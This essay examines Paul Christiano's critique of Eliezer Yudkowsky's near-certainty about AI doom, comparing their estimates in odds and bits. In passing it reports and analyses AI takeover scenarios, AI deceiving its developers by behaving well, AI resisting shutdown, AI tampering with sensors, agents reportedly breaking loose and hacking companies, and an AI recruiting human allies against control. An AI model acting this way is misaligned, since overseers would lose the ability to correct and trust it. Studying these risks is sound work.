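# Christiano's critique of Yudkowsky's confidence in AI doom

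## What Yudkowsky and Christiano each believe about AI risk

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced artificial intelligence for about two decades, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which argued that AI was on course to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Christiano also thought that AI might well end human control of the future, but he disputed that the arguments in the list justified Yudkowsky's level of certainty.

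AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. People in this debate use "doom" loosely, sometimes for human extinction and sometimes for humans permanently losing control of AI systems, and so of their own future. People could survive a loss of control, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

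### The two researchers

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and is still a research fellow there. He also founded LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place. In its early work, MIRI tried to specify an agent that would neither resist being shut down nor try to cause the shutdown. By Yudkowsky's account, it failed. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for alarm to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

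Christiano came to the subject through machine learning. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. Patel (2026), in the November interview *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of ARC again.

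### What "AGI Ruin" claims

The list has 43 numbered points. Yudkowsky called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and published it because he had several times failed to write a better one. He would have accepted a powerful AGI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even without proof that it was safe or an exact match with human values. He argued that developers were not on course to manage even that with the techniques they had. He did think the problem could be solved in principle. Given a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turn out to work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) in six months.

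Yudkowsky argued that nobody will get a hundred years of trial and error to work out how to align AI. At some point developers will switch on the first AI able to overpower humanity, and he called their attempt to align it the first critical try. If it fails, no one will be left to correct the mistake. He granted that developers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. But he still saw most of the danger in the first critical try, because developers must get every essential thing right at once, with no authority to tell them which things are essential.

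Yudkowsky thought waiting would not solve this. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The first developer with a safe AGI would therefore need to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He meant it as a rough measure of how powerful, and so how dangerous, the AI would have to be, and did not advocate doing it.

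Yudkowsky also argued that many of the dangers appear only at high levels of capability, which limits what tests on weaker systems can reveal. For example, an AI can't behave well in order to deceive its programmers until it is capable enough to understand its situation. If that problem first arises at a roughly typical level of capability, he reasoned, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will arise later. Researchers also can't safely give an AI a real chance to kill and replace its operators. They can stage an imitation of that choice for a weak system and train it to choose well, but Yudkowsky expected such training to fail in a system that was much smarter and thought in quite different ways. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception once they became capable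 enough, very quickly by evolutionary standards.

The last part of the list concerns the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier. He said he could immediately point to gaping holes in every plan he knew of. He thought most alignment researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars of new funding would mostly produce noise.

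### Christiano's reply

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements and ends with an assessment of how Yudkowsky reasons. He described the disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", so they are best read as a record of an experienced researcher's views on questions such as how abruptly AI will improve and how much it can help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. In the closing assessment, Christiano makes his main criticism, that Yudkowsky asserts things far more confidently than his arguments justify, and offers to test both men's judgement by making predictions.

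Christiano shares some of Yudkowsky's worries about AI, and readers who overlook this will mistake their dispute for one between an optimist and an alarmist. The first agreement Christiano lists is that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He considered this much more likely than humanity destroying itself with physical technologies. He thought it could happen in a sudden coup that left people little opportunity to resist, and he complained that people keep replacing this possibility with more boring stories.

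Christiano wrote that catastrophically risky AI systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until those systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. He thought even a consensus might achieve little. In 2019 he had thought humanity was as likely as not to rise to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID made him less hopeful.

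Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large effects on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. Christiano thought it was more likely to take years than decades, and he saw a real chance that it would take months. This is slower than Yudkowsky expects, but much faster than Christiano thought most of the intellectual world expected.

Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the critical try, the first time it counts, but he disagreed that they can learn little about it from experiments and failures before then. He also agreed that no existing plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision, though he doubted that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted. In the comments, he explained that he had put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was saying everything was fine.

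### Their estimates, 2022 to 2026

In the same comments, Christiano put the risk of humanity losing control of the future to AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and the risk of extinction a bit lower. One reader replied that they were relieved, and would have guessed anything from 30% to 90%.

In April 2023 Christiano still put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. He gave a separate figure, near 50%, for the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Because the second figure covers more than takeover, quoting it as his takeover estimate makes him sound at least twice as pessimistic as he was.

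Christiano used the 99.99% figure as a contrast, and it should not be read as Yudkowsky's estimate. In 2022 Yudkowsky mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. His list describes the whole difficulty as getting to anything "less than roughly certain to kill everybody", and in another post that year he called survival "unattainable". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found his pessimism unchanged when his book came out. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, reports that at their first meeting Yudkowsky told the reporter there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. He said this in conversation, without specifying a timeframe or conditions, so the figure should not be treated as precise.

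Yudkowsky's written position is conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that he co-wrote for MIRI, called human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, but added that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Someone who holds this view can be nearly certain of disaster if superintelligence gets built, but somewhat less certain of disaster overall, because governments might stop it from being built. Yudkowsky has not softened since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the book's first anniversary in September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI that May and were hacking other companies by July, and appealed for "all hands on deck".

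Christiano has grown more worried, mainly about the near future. When he joined OpenAI's board, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so he evidently expected the yearly risk to rise. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, meant to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

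Ten weeks later he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, a headline that leaves out the comparison with 1%. Christiano may not have changed his mind at all between September and November, because 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. He also said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. That month he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he described how an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

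Christiano's timelines changed more than his risk estimates did. In 2022, in the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he guessed about a 15% chance of a "singularity", meaning runaway technological change, by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if the industry did not slow down. When he asked in 2022 whether shorter timelines should change his disagreements with Yudkowsky, a commenter answered that most of them would still hold but that his probability of doom should go up significantly.

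### The gap in odds and bits

Odds are better than percentages for comparing estimates close to 100%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A 99% risk has odds of 99 to 1, which are 99 × 4 = 396 times as large.

Odds also make it simple to describe the effect of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds, and is called one bit of evidence. The number of bits between two estimates is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which their odds differ, so a factor of 396 is about 8.6 doublings, or 8.6 bits.

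| Probability of doom | Odds | Factor from 20% | Bits from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 396 | 8.6 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 796 | 9.6 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 39,996 | 15.3 |

It therefore matters which figure one assigns to Yudkowsky. Less than one percentage point separates 99% from 99.99%, but the difference in bits is 6.7, more than three times the distance from 20% to 50%. Yudkowsky's own figure of 99.5% is 9.6 bits from Christiano's 20%. To get from Christiano's estimate to Yudkowsky's, someone would need nine or ten independent observations, each twice as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. The gap could also come from different starting assumptions, or from different conclusions drawn from the same facts. The comparison mixes two outcomes, since Christiano's 20% was for loss of control and Yudkowsky's 99.5% was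 for death. Christiano thought extinction less likely than loss of control, so the gap for extinction alone is somewhat wider.

Christiano's growing alarm has done little to close the gap. In November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within the year at one in three and the risk of an AI takeover in that time at significantly above 10%, assuming the industry does not slow down. If AI could take over within the year only if superintelligence arrived in that time, these figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% once superintelligence exists. At exactly 30%, he would still be 8.9 bits away from 99.5%, and at 50% he would be 7.6 bits away.

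## Christiano's argument that the confidence exceeds the case

Christiano set out his main criticism in the last part of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, under the heading "My take on Eliezer's takes". He credited Yudkowsky with many good considerations and fairly clear arguments for them, but found his confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He wrote this part as loose bullet points. Put in order, his reasoning goes like this:

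1. Yudkowsky's list contains little new evidence. It mostly reasons from first principles, or draws controversial conclusions from facts that nobody disputes.
2. Much of his confidence therefore comes from intuitions and ways of thinking, which he feels that experience has supported.
3. If experience had supported them strongly, they would help him predict events better than people who lack them, or he could turn them into arguments that survive criticism.
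4. Christiano has seen neither from him.
5. People who do not share the intuitions therefore have only the stated arguments to go on.
6. Those arguments justify serious worry about AI, but fall well short of justifying near-certainty.

The last two steps are about what other people should believe. Christiano also repeatedly calls Yudkowsky himself overconfident, and that charge requires the further assumption that Yudkowsky has no better grounds than the ones he has shown.

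### Why good intuitions should show

The argument depends mostly on the third step. For observation alone to move someone from Christiano's 20% to Yudkowsky's 99.5%, what they observed would have to be about 800 times as probable in a doomed world as in a safe one. A way of thinking that fitted the past 20 years that much better should have some advantage in forecasting the next few. Christiano offered to make predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show this advantage. He also offered to pick some questions at random, and expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse than him on those.

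Yudkowsky could object that his views concern superintelligence and have few observable consequences before it arrives. Christiano had noticed this, and complained that Yudkowsky often identifies something important in the long run and then asserts, without evidence or argument, that it will matter early, though never so early that present events could count against it. Christiano thought this made Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess. A view can be true without having made testable predictions, but if Yudkowsky's has made none, the past 20 years can't have tested it, and he would have to stop counting them as evidence for it.

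Christiano also saw no practical signs of understanding from Yudkowsky, such as completed technological projects. He thought that was OK, but it made him expect even more strongly that intuitions backed by real evidence would lead to predictions or careful arguments.

Christiano allowed that someone can develop good intuitions without forecasting events. A mathematician may have an excellent sense of whether a theorem is true, gained entirely from proving other theorems. But if two mathematicians have each proved many similar theorems and disagree about a new one, neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to experience. They have to look for a proof, under rules of logic that both accept. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky should similarly set out his arguments and answer legitimate objections to them.

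AI risk has nothing as decisive as a proof, so two careful people could examine the same argument and still disagree about how strong it is. The analogy still explains why Yudkowsky's long experience can't settle his dispute with Christiano, who has also spent years on the problem. Christiano thought most of the arguments behind Yudkowsky's position had never appeared in public in a form others could examine. He also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an "ideological Turing test", stating his opponents' views well enough to be mistaken for one of them.

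Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, liked the analogy. In the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he credited Yudkowsky with a very good sense of where progress is heading in general, as long as the question is highly abstract. He expected alignment solutions to depend on details that such intuitions leave out. He advised people who found the intuitions compelling to work them out in toy models instead of defending them at a high level.

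Christiano pointed to a report by ARC, his own organisation, as an existing example of careful writing about the difficulties of alignment. The report was about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten overlapped with Yudkowsky's. One was that an AI may learn to tamper with the sensors people use to judge its work. So Christiano accepted much of the technical case for worry, and had written some of it himself, without being anywhere near 99% confident of doom.

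### Intuitions nobody else holds and grounds nobody else has seen

Intuitions can be "unshared" because other experts do not hold them, or because their owner has not disclosed the reasons for them. Christiano argues mainly from the lack of agreement. He assumes that Yudkowsky has said roughly what he thinks, and finds that he himself and others do not reach the same certainty from the same facts. He also complains that the arguments are not publicly available, but he attributes this to a lack of effort to write them down. He suggests that people who find Yudkowsky's position important should do it if Yudkowsky does not have the energy.

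Ngo raised the possibility that Yudkowsky had strong intuitions about the details of how intelligence works that he was unwilling to publish, and that these greatly increased his confidence in his public claims. A researcher could have a good reason to keep such intuitions private, since a real insight into intelligence might help others build AGI sooner. Ngo thought it was then up to Yudkowsky to say that he had undisclosed grounds, so that others could take their existence into account.

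Announcing that he has secret grounds would help Yudkowsky only a little, because people would learn that he finds them convincing but would still have to decide how far to trust his judgement. But it would weaken the charge that he is overconfident by his own standards, because that charge depends on the assumption that he has already shown his best reasons.

### Three cases of confidence outrunning argument

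Christiano first disagreed with Yudkowsky about what people can learn from failures. He accepted the point about the critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of conflating it with a further claim, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers could make progress in the ordinary way, because they already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding neural networks that they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions. He thought the real trouble was that nothing forces developers to do this work before they build AGI, which makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but does not make the science much harder.

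The charge of equivocation is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who had granted that weaker systems can teach people many things. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, he also considers deliberately producing dangerous problems early to study them. For this to help, he argues, researchers would have to foresee all the problems that will appear later, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still work on the real problems. He says, with ironic understatement, that this "sounds possibly kinda hard", but he doesn't estimate how much the lessons would carry over, and his near-certainty depends on very little carrying over.

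Yudkowsky had argued that many other problems will show up only after AIs start behaving well in order to deceive their developers. Christiano replied that this order hardly changes the overall odds, because developers who fail to solve deception will die of it before the later problems matter, and those who solve it can go on to study the rest. One commenter, taking a position between the two, argued that even developers who learned everything they could beforehand might meet failures that nobody could have prepared for. The commenter thought the danger would depend on how common those failures are and on how long people must rely on dangerous systems before AI research assistants solve alignment.

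Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected or switched off. MIRI had failed to specify an agent that would accept being shut down, but Christiano did not think this was much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Society had put very little effort into the problem, and he believed MIRI would fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

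Much depends on that judgement of MIRI. Suppose corrigibility had a 50% chance of being workable before MIRI tried. If MIRI had a 90% chance of failing even at a workable version, its failure raises the probability that corrigibility is unworkable to only 53%. If that chance was 10%, the probability rises to 91%. Yudkowsky can reply that he saw how the attempts failed, and that repeated failures with a common cause are stronger evidence than the fact of failure alone. To persuade others on that basis, he would have to show them the common cause. Christiano concluded that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is. He added that it may well be very hard, and that people may well fail even if it is easy.

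The clearest case is interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside a neural network. Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about how much people could understand and what they could do with that understanding, while "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". Yet he agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too optimistic. He wrote that he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made the same claims with moderate confidence. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky's position came mostly from general intuitions, which he found much less persuasive from someone who knew little about the subject.

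Christiano argued that Yudkowsky makes a logical error about research of this kind. Yudkowsky often objects to a particular way of carrying out a project, such as using interpretability tools during training, but showing that one version fails is much easier than showing that every version will. Future researchers will choose the details, and they will know more by then. Someone who confidently predicts failure therefore has to address the best existing proposals and consider whether the objections to them will still be hard to overcome later.

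### Whether an expert can be right without being able to explain why

Ngo had written that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would not have found them so hard to explain. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, challenged this by asking why an expert couldn't have correct intuitions before being able to put them into words. Davis argued that people who do not trust the expert can reasonably demand an explanation, but that the expert's own confidence should depend on whether they are right, not on how easily they can convince others.

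Davis is right, and his objection applies to the extra assumption Christiano needs to call Yudkowsky himself overconfident. Being bad at explaining something is weak evidence of being wrong about it. A chess master may see at once that a position is lost but struggle to say why.

Christiano agreed that intuition could lead someone to high confidence that they couldn't explain in a form others could check. But he still thought that an expert's intuitions usually, and perhaps always, need some grounding in predictions, including the many unspoken ones that people make whenever they do something practical. Each game tests the chess master's judgement, whereas Yudkowsky's intuitions about superintelligence have had no such test. So after Davis's objection, Christiano's complaint depends less on how badly Yudkowsky explains his intuitions than on whether anything has ever corrected them when they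 were wrong.

Ngo thought that how far to trust experts who cannot explain themselves was a judgement call. He said that experts should find it much easier to explain an idea to other experts than to the public, and much easier to get other experts to understand it than to persuade them of it. He added that people are more likely to have correct intuitions if they have a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen those intuitions. Ngo did not think Yudkowsky did particularly well on any of these three points. In their debate, he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than explanations of past events. Yudkowsky seemed confused that Ngo cared about this, and Ngo came away trusting Yudkowsky's intuitions less.

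Ngo and Christiano were both opponents of Yudkowsky, so if they failed to understand him, the fault may have been partly theirs. That makes Ngo's test about evidence the most useful to outsiders, since anyone can check whether a person has said in advance what they expect to see if they are right.

### Christiano's own reliance on intuition

Christiano can also be accused of more confidence than his argument supports. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not check the work of an AI proposing a pivotal act, and Christiano counted contributions to alignment research as pivotal acts. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because, he said, checking research and development work is far easier than producing it "in virtually every domain". He supported this only with practical experience. When he later defended the idea, his examples were that reviewing a paper is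 easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and that people can tell whether software is useful to them more easily than they can write it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the general claim is false. He thought many people had taken it from computer science, where most experts believe that some problems in a class called NP are much harder to solve than to check. But NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so that belief doesn't apply to problems outside the class. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a line, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

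He also gave a more practical example. Someone building an app pays a contractor for one part, gets back a large chunk of code, and has to verify that it does what they want and has no security holes. Some tools can prove such things mathematically, but stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. The buyer may also have to check code that uses methods they don't understand, which they could avoid if they were writing it themselves.

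Christiano answered with the example of a buyer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Such a pile is easy to make, but it is very hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies. The buyer doesn't need to settle that, because they can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that baffles them. Christiano accepted that checking is no easier than producing in plenty of cases, but was less sure that those cases matter.

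Wentworth thought they matter when there is an adversary. Sending back doubtful work offers little protection against a supplier who searches for bad work that looks good, and a misaligned AI could be such a supplier. He granted that some properties of an AI or a plan will be easy to check, but denied that these include everything people need to survive. Tests of language models as checkers lend his worry some support. Across 12 benchmarks, the checkers detected weak models' mistakes more easily than strong models' mistakes. None of those models was trying to deceive its checker, so the tests provide little evidence about the case Wentworth feared most.

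Wentworth's counterexamples show that Christiano's rule does not hold in "virtually every domain". Christiano had stated it more confidently than his evidence allowed, the same fault he found in Yudkowsky. But his disagreement with Yudkowsky does not depend on the rule, because it requires only a fair chance that people will be able to check enough of an AI's alignment research to benefit from it. Christiano added that this was not part of his central hopes anyway. The exchange also went roughly as he thought such disputes should. He gave his reasons, Wentworth found exceptions, and they were left with a narrower disagreement about adversaries.

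### Whether a moderate estimate needs less support

Christiano tends to start from middling probabilities. In the comments he argued with Yudkowsky about when an AI that learns by imitating people would develop goals of its own. He wrote that 50% seemed "a more reasonable place to be a priori", and that Yudkowsky therefore had to argue for something else. He apologised for the move, knowing that Yudkowsky hated it.

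Yudkowsky has some reason to dispute that his estimate needs much more evidence than Christiano's, because the comparison depends on the starting probability. From 50%, it takes 2 bits of evidence to reach Christiano's 20% and 7.6 to reach 99.5%. Nothing makes 50% the right place to start when asking whether AI will end human control. Someone struck that no past technology has done so might start at one in a thousand. From there, reaching Christiano's 20% would take 8 bits, nearly as many as the 9.6 that separate him from Yudkowsky. A sceptic could object that Christiano, too, has mostly stated his views without argument.

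A better reason to hold extreme estimates to a higher standard is that they leave very little room for mistakes. Suppose that Yudkowsky's reasoning, if sound, makes disaster certain, and that if it contains a serious flaw the risk is 20%. He can then hold an overall estimate of 99.5% only if the chance of a flaw is about 0.6% or less. A 10% chance of a flaw would lower his estimate to 92%. If Christiano has the same 10% chance of being wrong, and disaster is certain if he is, his estimate rises from 20% to 28%. Measured in log-odds, Yudkowsky's estimate moves by 4.1 bits and Christiano's by 0.6.

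Christiano thought many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI systems behave outside their training conditions were roughly right, but far too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away. If an argument has six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being correct, all six are correct only 53% of the time, and a 10% chance of error per step is not a harsh assumption for reasoning of this kind. Yudkowsky would be in a much stronger position if he had several separate arguments, each sufficient on its own, because a flaw in one would not undermine the others.

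## Yudkowsky's replies and the case for high confidence

Yudkowsky answered in the comments the next day, 20 June 2022. He agreed "for the record" that Christiano's post was a solid contribution, but asked why people had kept such disagreements private. He also asked for a plain list of the difficulties in ARC's report, which Christiano had cited as an example of careful writing on alignment.

The complaint about privacy is reasonable, since Yudkowsky could hardly answer objections that nobody had published. But neither the complaint nor the request is a new reason to share his confidence.

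They also debated AI systems that learn by imitating people, which might help with alignment research while having no goals of their own. Yudkowsky argued that, in the limit, imitating human thought yields a system that does its own optimisation, meaning it searches for ways to bring about particular outcomes. Christiano replied that the question is when this happens, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument about timing. If it happens only after AI has done a great deal of useful alignment research, Yudkowsky's point about the limit matters much less.

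An alignment researcher who leaned towards Yudkowsky's side later supplied part of such an argument in a LessWrong review of Christiano's post. Training a system purely to imitate people rewards it as much for copying their spelling and style as for getting the answer right, so an agent designed for the task itself could do as well with far fewer resources. Developers can make an imitator more capable by adding reinforcement learning, as they already do with language models, but it then stops simulating a person. This is a reason to expect the change early, though it depends on developers' choices as well as on imitation.

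### A deep theory without advance predictions

Yudkowsky had defended his confidence at more length in 2021, in a written debate with Ngo about AI risk that Soares moderated. Much of the debate was about expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky expects that any AI that can solve enough new problems will work roughly like this. Such an AI would try to steer the future towards whatever it ended up wanting, and would have reason to remove people who stood in its way.

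Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made. He thought deep theories tend to explain things in unexpected areas, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. He also thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and predicting new facts seemed to him almost the only reliable protection against this.

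Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions look unimpressive only because common sense already makes them. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody, but without evolution there would be no reason to expect organisms to enjoy sex more than rolling down hills. He thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because human brains shaped by natural selection on the savanna turned out to be able to reach the moon. He said there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. In his view, people who decline out of modesty to reason from these examples end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

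Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory. Under Bayes' rule, if a theory really implies a fact, it makes no difference whether someone learned the fact before or after deriving it. Ngo worried that a person who already knows a fact can persuade themselves that the theory implies it. Advance predictions help because they test the person's reasoning as well as the theory. Yudkowsky's examples also support only part of what he needs to show. They suggest that a capable AI will pursue goals, but provide little evidence about how much developers can influence which goals it has.

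Yudkowsky claimed less certainty about AI doom than about physics. If someone proposed a perpetual motion machine, he said, he would tell them it can't be built. With AI, he would say how things looked and watch for a "miracle", meaning a helpful event that his model does not predict. Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save humanity. Yudkowsky doubted that numbers were much use, but said the chance was less than 10%, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of a miracle. That answer covers a wide range of confidence, since going from a 90% chance of disaster to 99.5% takes 4.5 bits of evidence.

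Ngo's best argument came from Yudkowsky's earlier work, which had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. Developers then made AI much more capable without it, partly by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky maintained that his old arguments were correct about their subject and that other things had happened first. Ngo pointed out that anyone making a forecast must also assume that nothing else will make the theory less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in a similar way. So a deep theory might justify great confidence about how a certain kind of AI would behave, but it can't show that nothing important will happen first.

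Ngo placed much of his hope in a period when AI could do impressive work without being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous level of ability was making two strawberries identical down to their cells. He expected the first AI that could do this to also be able to end the world. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was confident there would be no long period of half-capable AI before then, and Yudkowsky replied that such a period was "allowed". He later added that he had understated his confidence. He said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could greatly increase world GDP and was actually being used to do so, but that no single principle ruled it out.

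Yudkowsky also accused his critics of a double standard. He asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from the theories in Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He said much of the essay explained why those theories need not fit even the known rates of progress in human evolution. Ngo should have held both men to the same rule, although an estimate as extreme as Yudkowsky's leaves less room for mistakes.

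### Counting the requirements and the routes

Soares argued in a 2022 essay, "AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)", that survival needs many things to all go right, so any one failure is enough for disaster. He argued that the state of the world has to allow a good outcome, researchers have to solve the technical problem well enough, and the organisation that has the AI has to use it well. If survival needs four independent things and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

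Christiano thinks success is disjunctive too, because several approaches to alignment might work and people may need only one of them. If four independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

The two calculations differ so much because Soares's requires all four conditions to be met, while Christiano's requires at least one of four routes to work. Both also assume independence. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard, and each of Soares's requirements has an 80% chance of being met if alignment is fairly easy and a 20% chance if it is very hard. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all four rises from 6% to 21%. Correlation lowers the probability in Christiano's calculation. If there is a 60% chance that alignment is too hard for any of the four routes to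 work, and otherwise each has a 50% chance, then each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 59% to about 38%.

Survival probably has several requirements, each of which could be met in more than one way. To bring the chance of survival down to Yudkowsky's 0.5%, four independent requirements would each need about a 27% chance of being met, and ten would each need about a 59% chance. Someone could defend such numbers, but would have to argue for each one.

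Yudkowsky has himself warned against multiplying long lists of probabilities, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, applied the warning in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had listed five things that might prevent a misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone:

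| What might prevent disaster | Chance, if nothing earlier has | Chance of disaster remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Yudkowsky identified three mistakes people make with such a list. They don't adjust later probabilities enough when they imagine an earlier stage going badly, they overlook other paths to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything. Harms found all three in the blogger's reasoning. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, for instance, alignment is probably harder than it seemed, and better methods are less likely to work. Cutting the third and fourth chances in the table to 30%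 each would raise the risk from 2.6% to 10.6%. Harms also listed paths to disaster missing from the table, such as people misusing an obedient AI, or AI gradually outcompeting humans.

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He replied that he had already taken the earlier failures into account, and that people can also err by forgetting to multiply. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but preferred to ask only whether people will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do.

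Yudkowsky's warning applies equally to lists of things that survival requires. Harms came close to making such a list when he objected to the 60% for a shutdown by naming five things it would need: the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrowed the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each leave about a one in three chance. But if people have noticed the danger, united and won, a ban becomes much more likely, so 80% may be too low for the last step. The same fallacy therefore undermines both the blogger's 2.6% risk and the 6% chance of survival.

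### What unknown problems do to the odds

The LessWrong reviewer was "quite sympathetic" to Christiano's charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that optimists about current methods were often overconfident too, though Christiano was less so than most.

The reviewer also thought Christiano had failed to address one of Yudkowsky's important points. If engineers overlook something in a rocket's design, the mistake is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. Similarly, if human flourishing is a narrow target, unknown problems make missing it more likely. On this view, people can't treat their ignorance as a reason to move their estimate back to 50%, and they should worry even if no single argument shows that AI will kill them.

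How far this supports near-certainty depends on how narrow the target is. A commenter on Harms's essay argued that an AI doesn't need to have solved all of ethics, only to act well in its role and avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms thought this was a good point, but that AI should meet a higher standard than humans, who less often get to transform the world. Another commenter suggested that an AI would only need to want to improve and start with a good knowledge of human values. Someone else replied that the AI would need to reflect on ethics in a very human way, and that current systems are nowhere near doing so. If that reply is wrong, and an AI that starts near the target would move toward it, many small errors would be recoverable and the comparison with a rocket would be too pessimistic.

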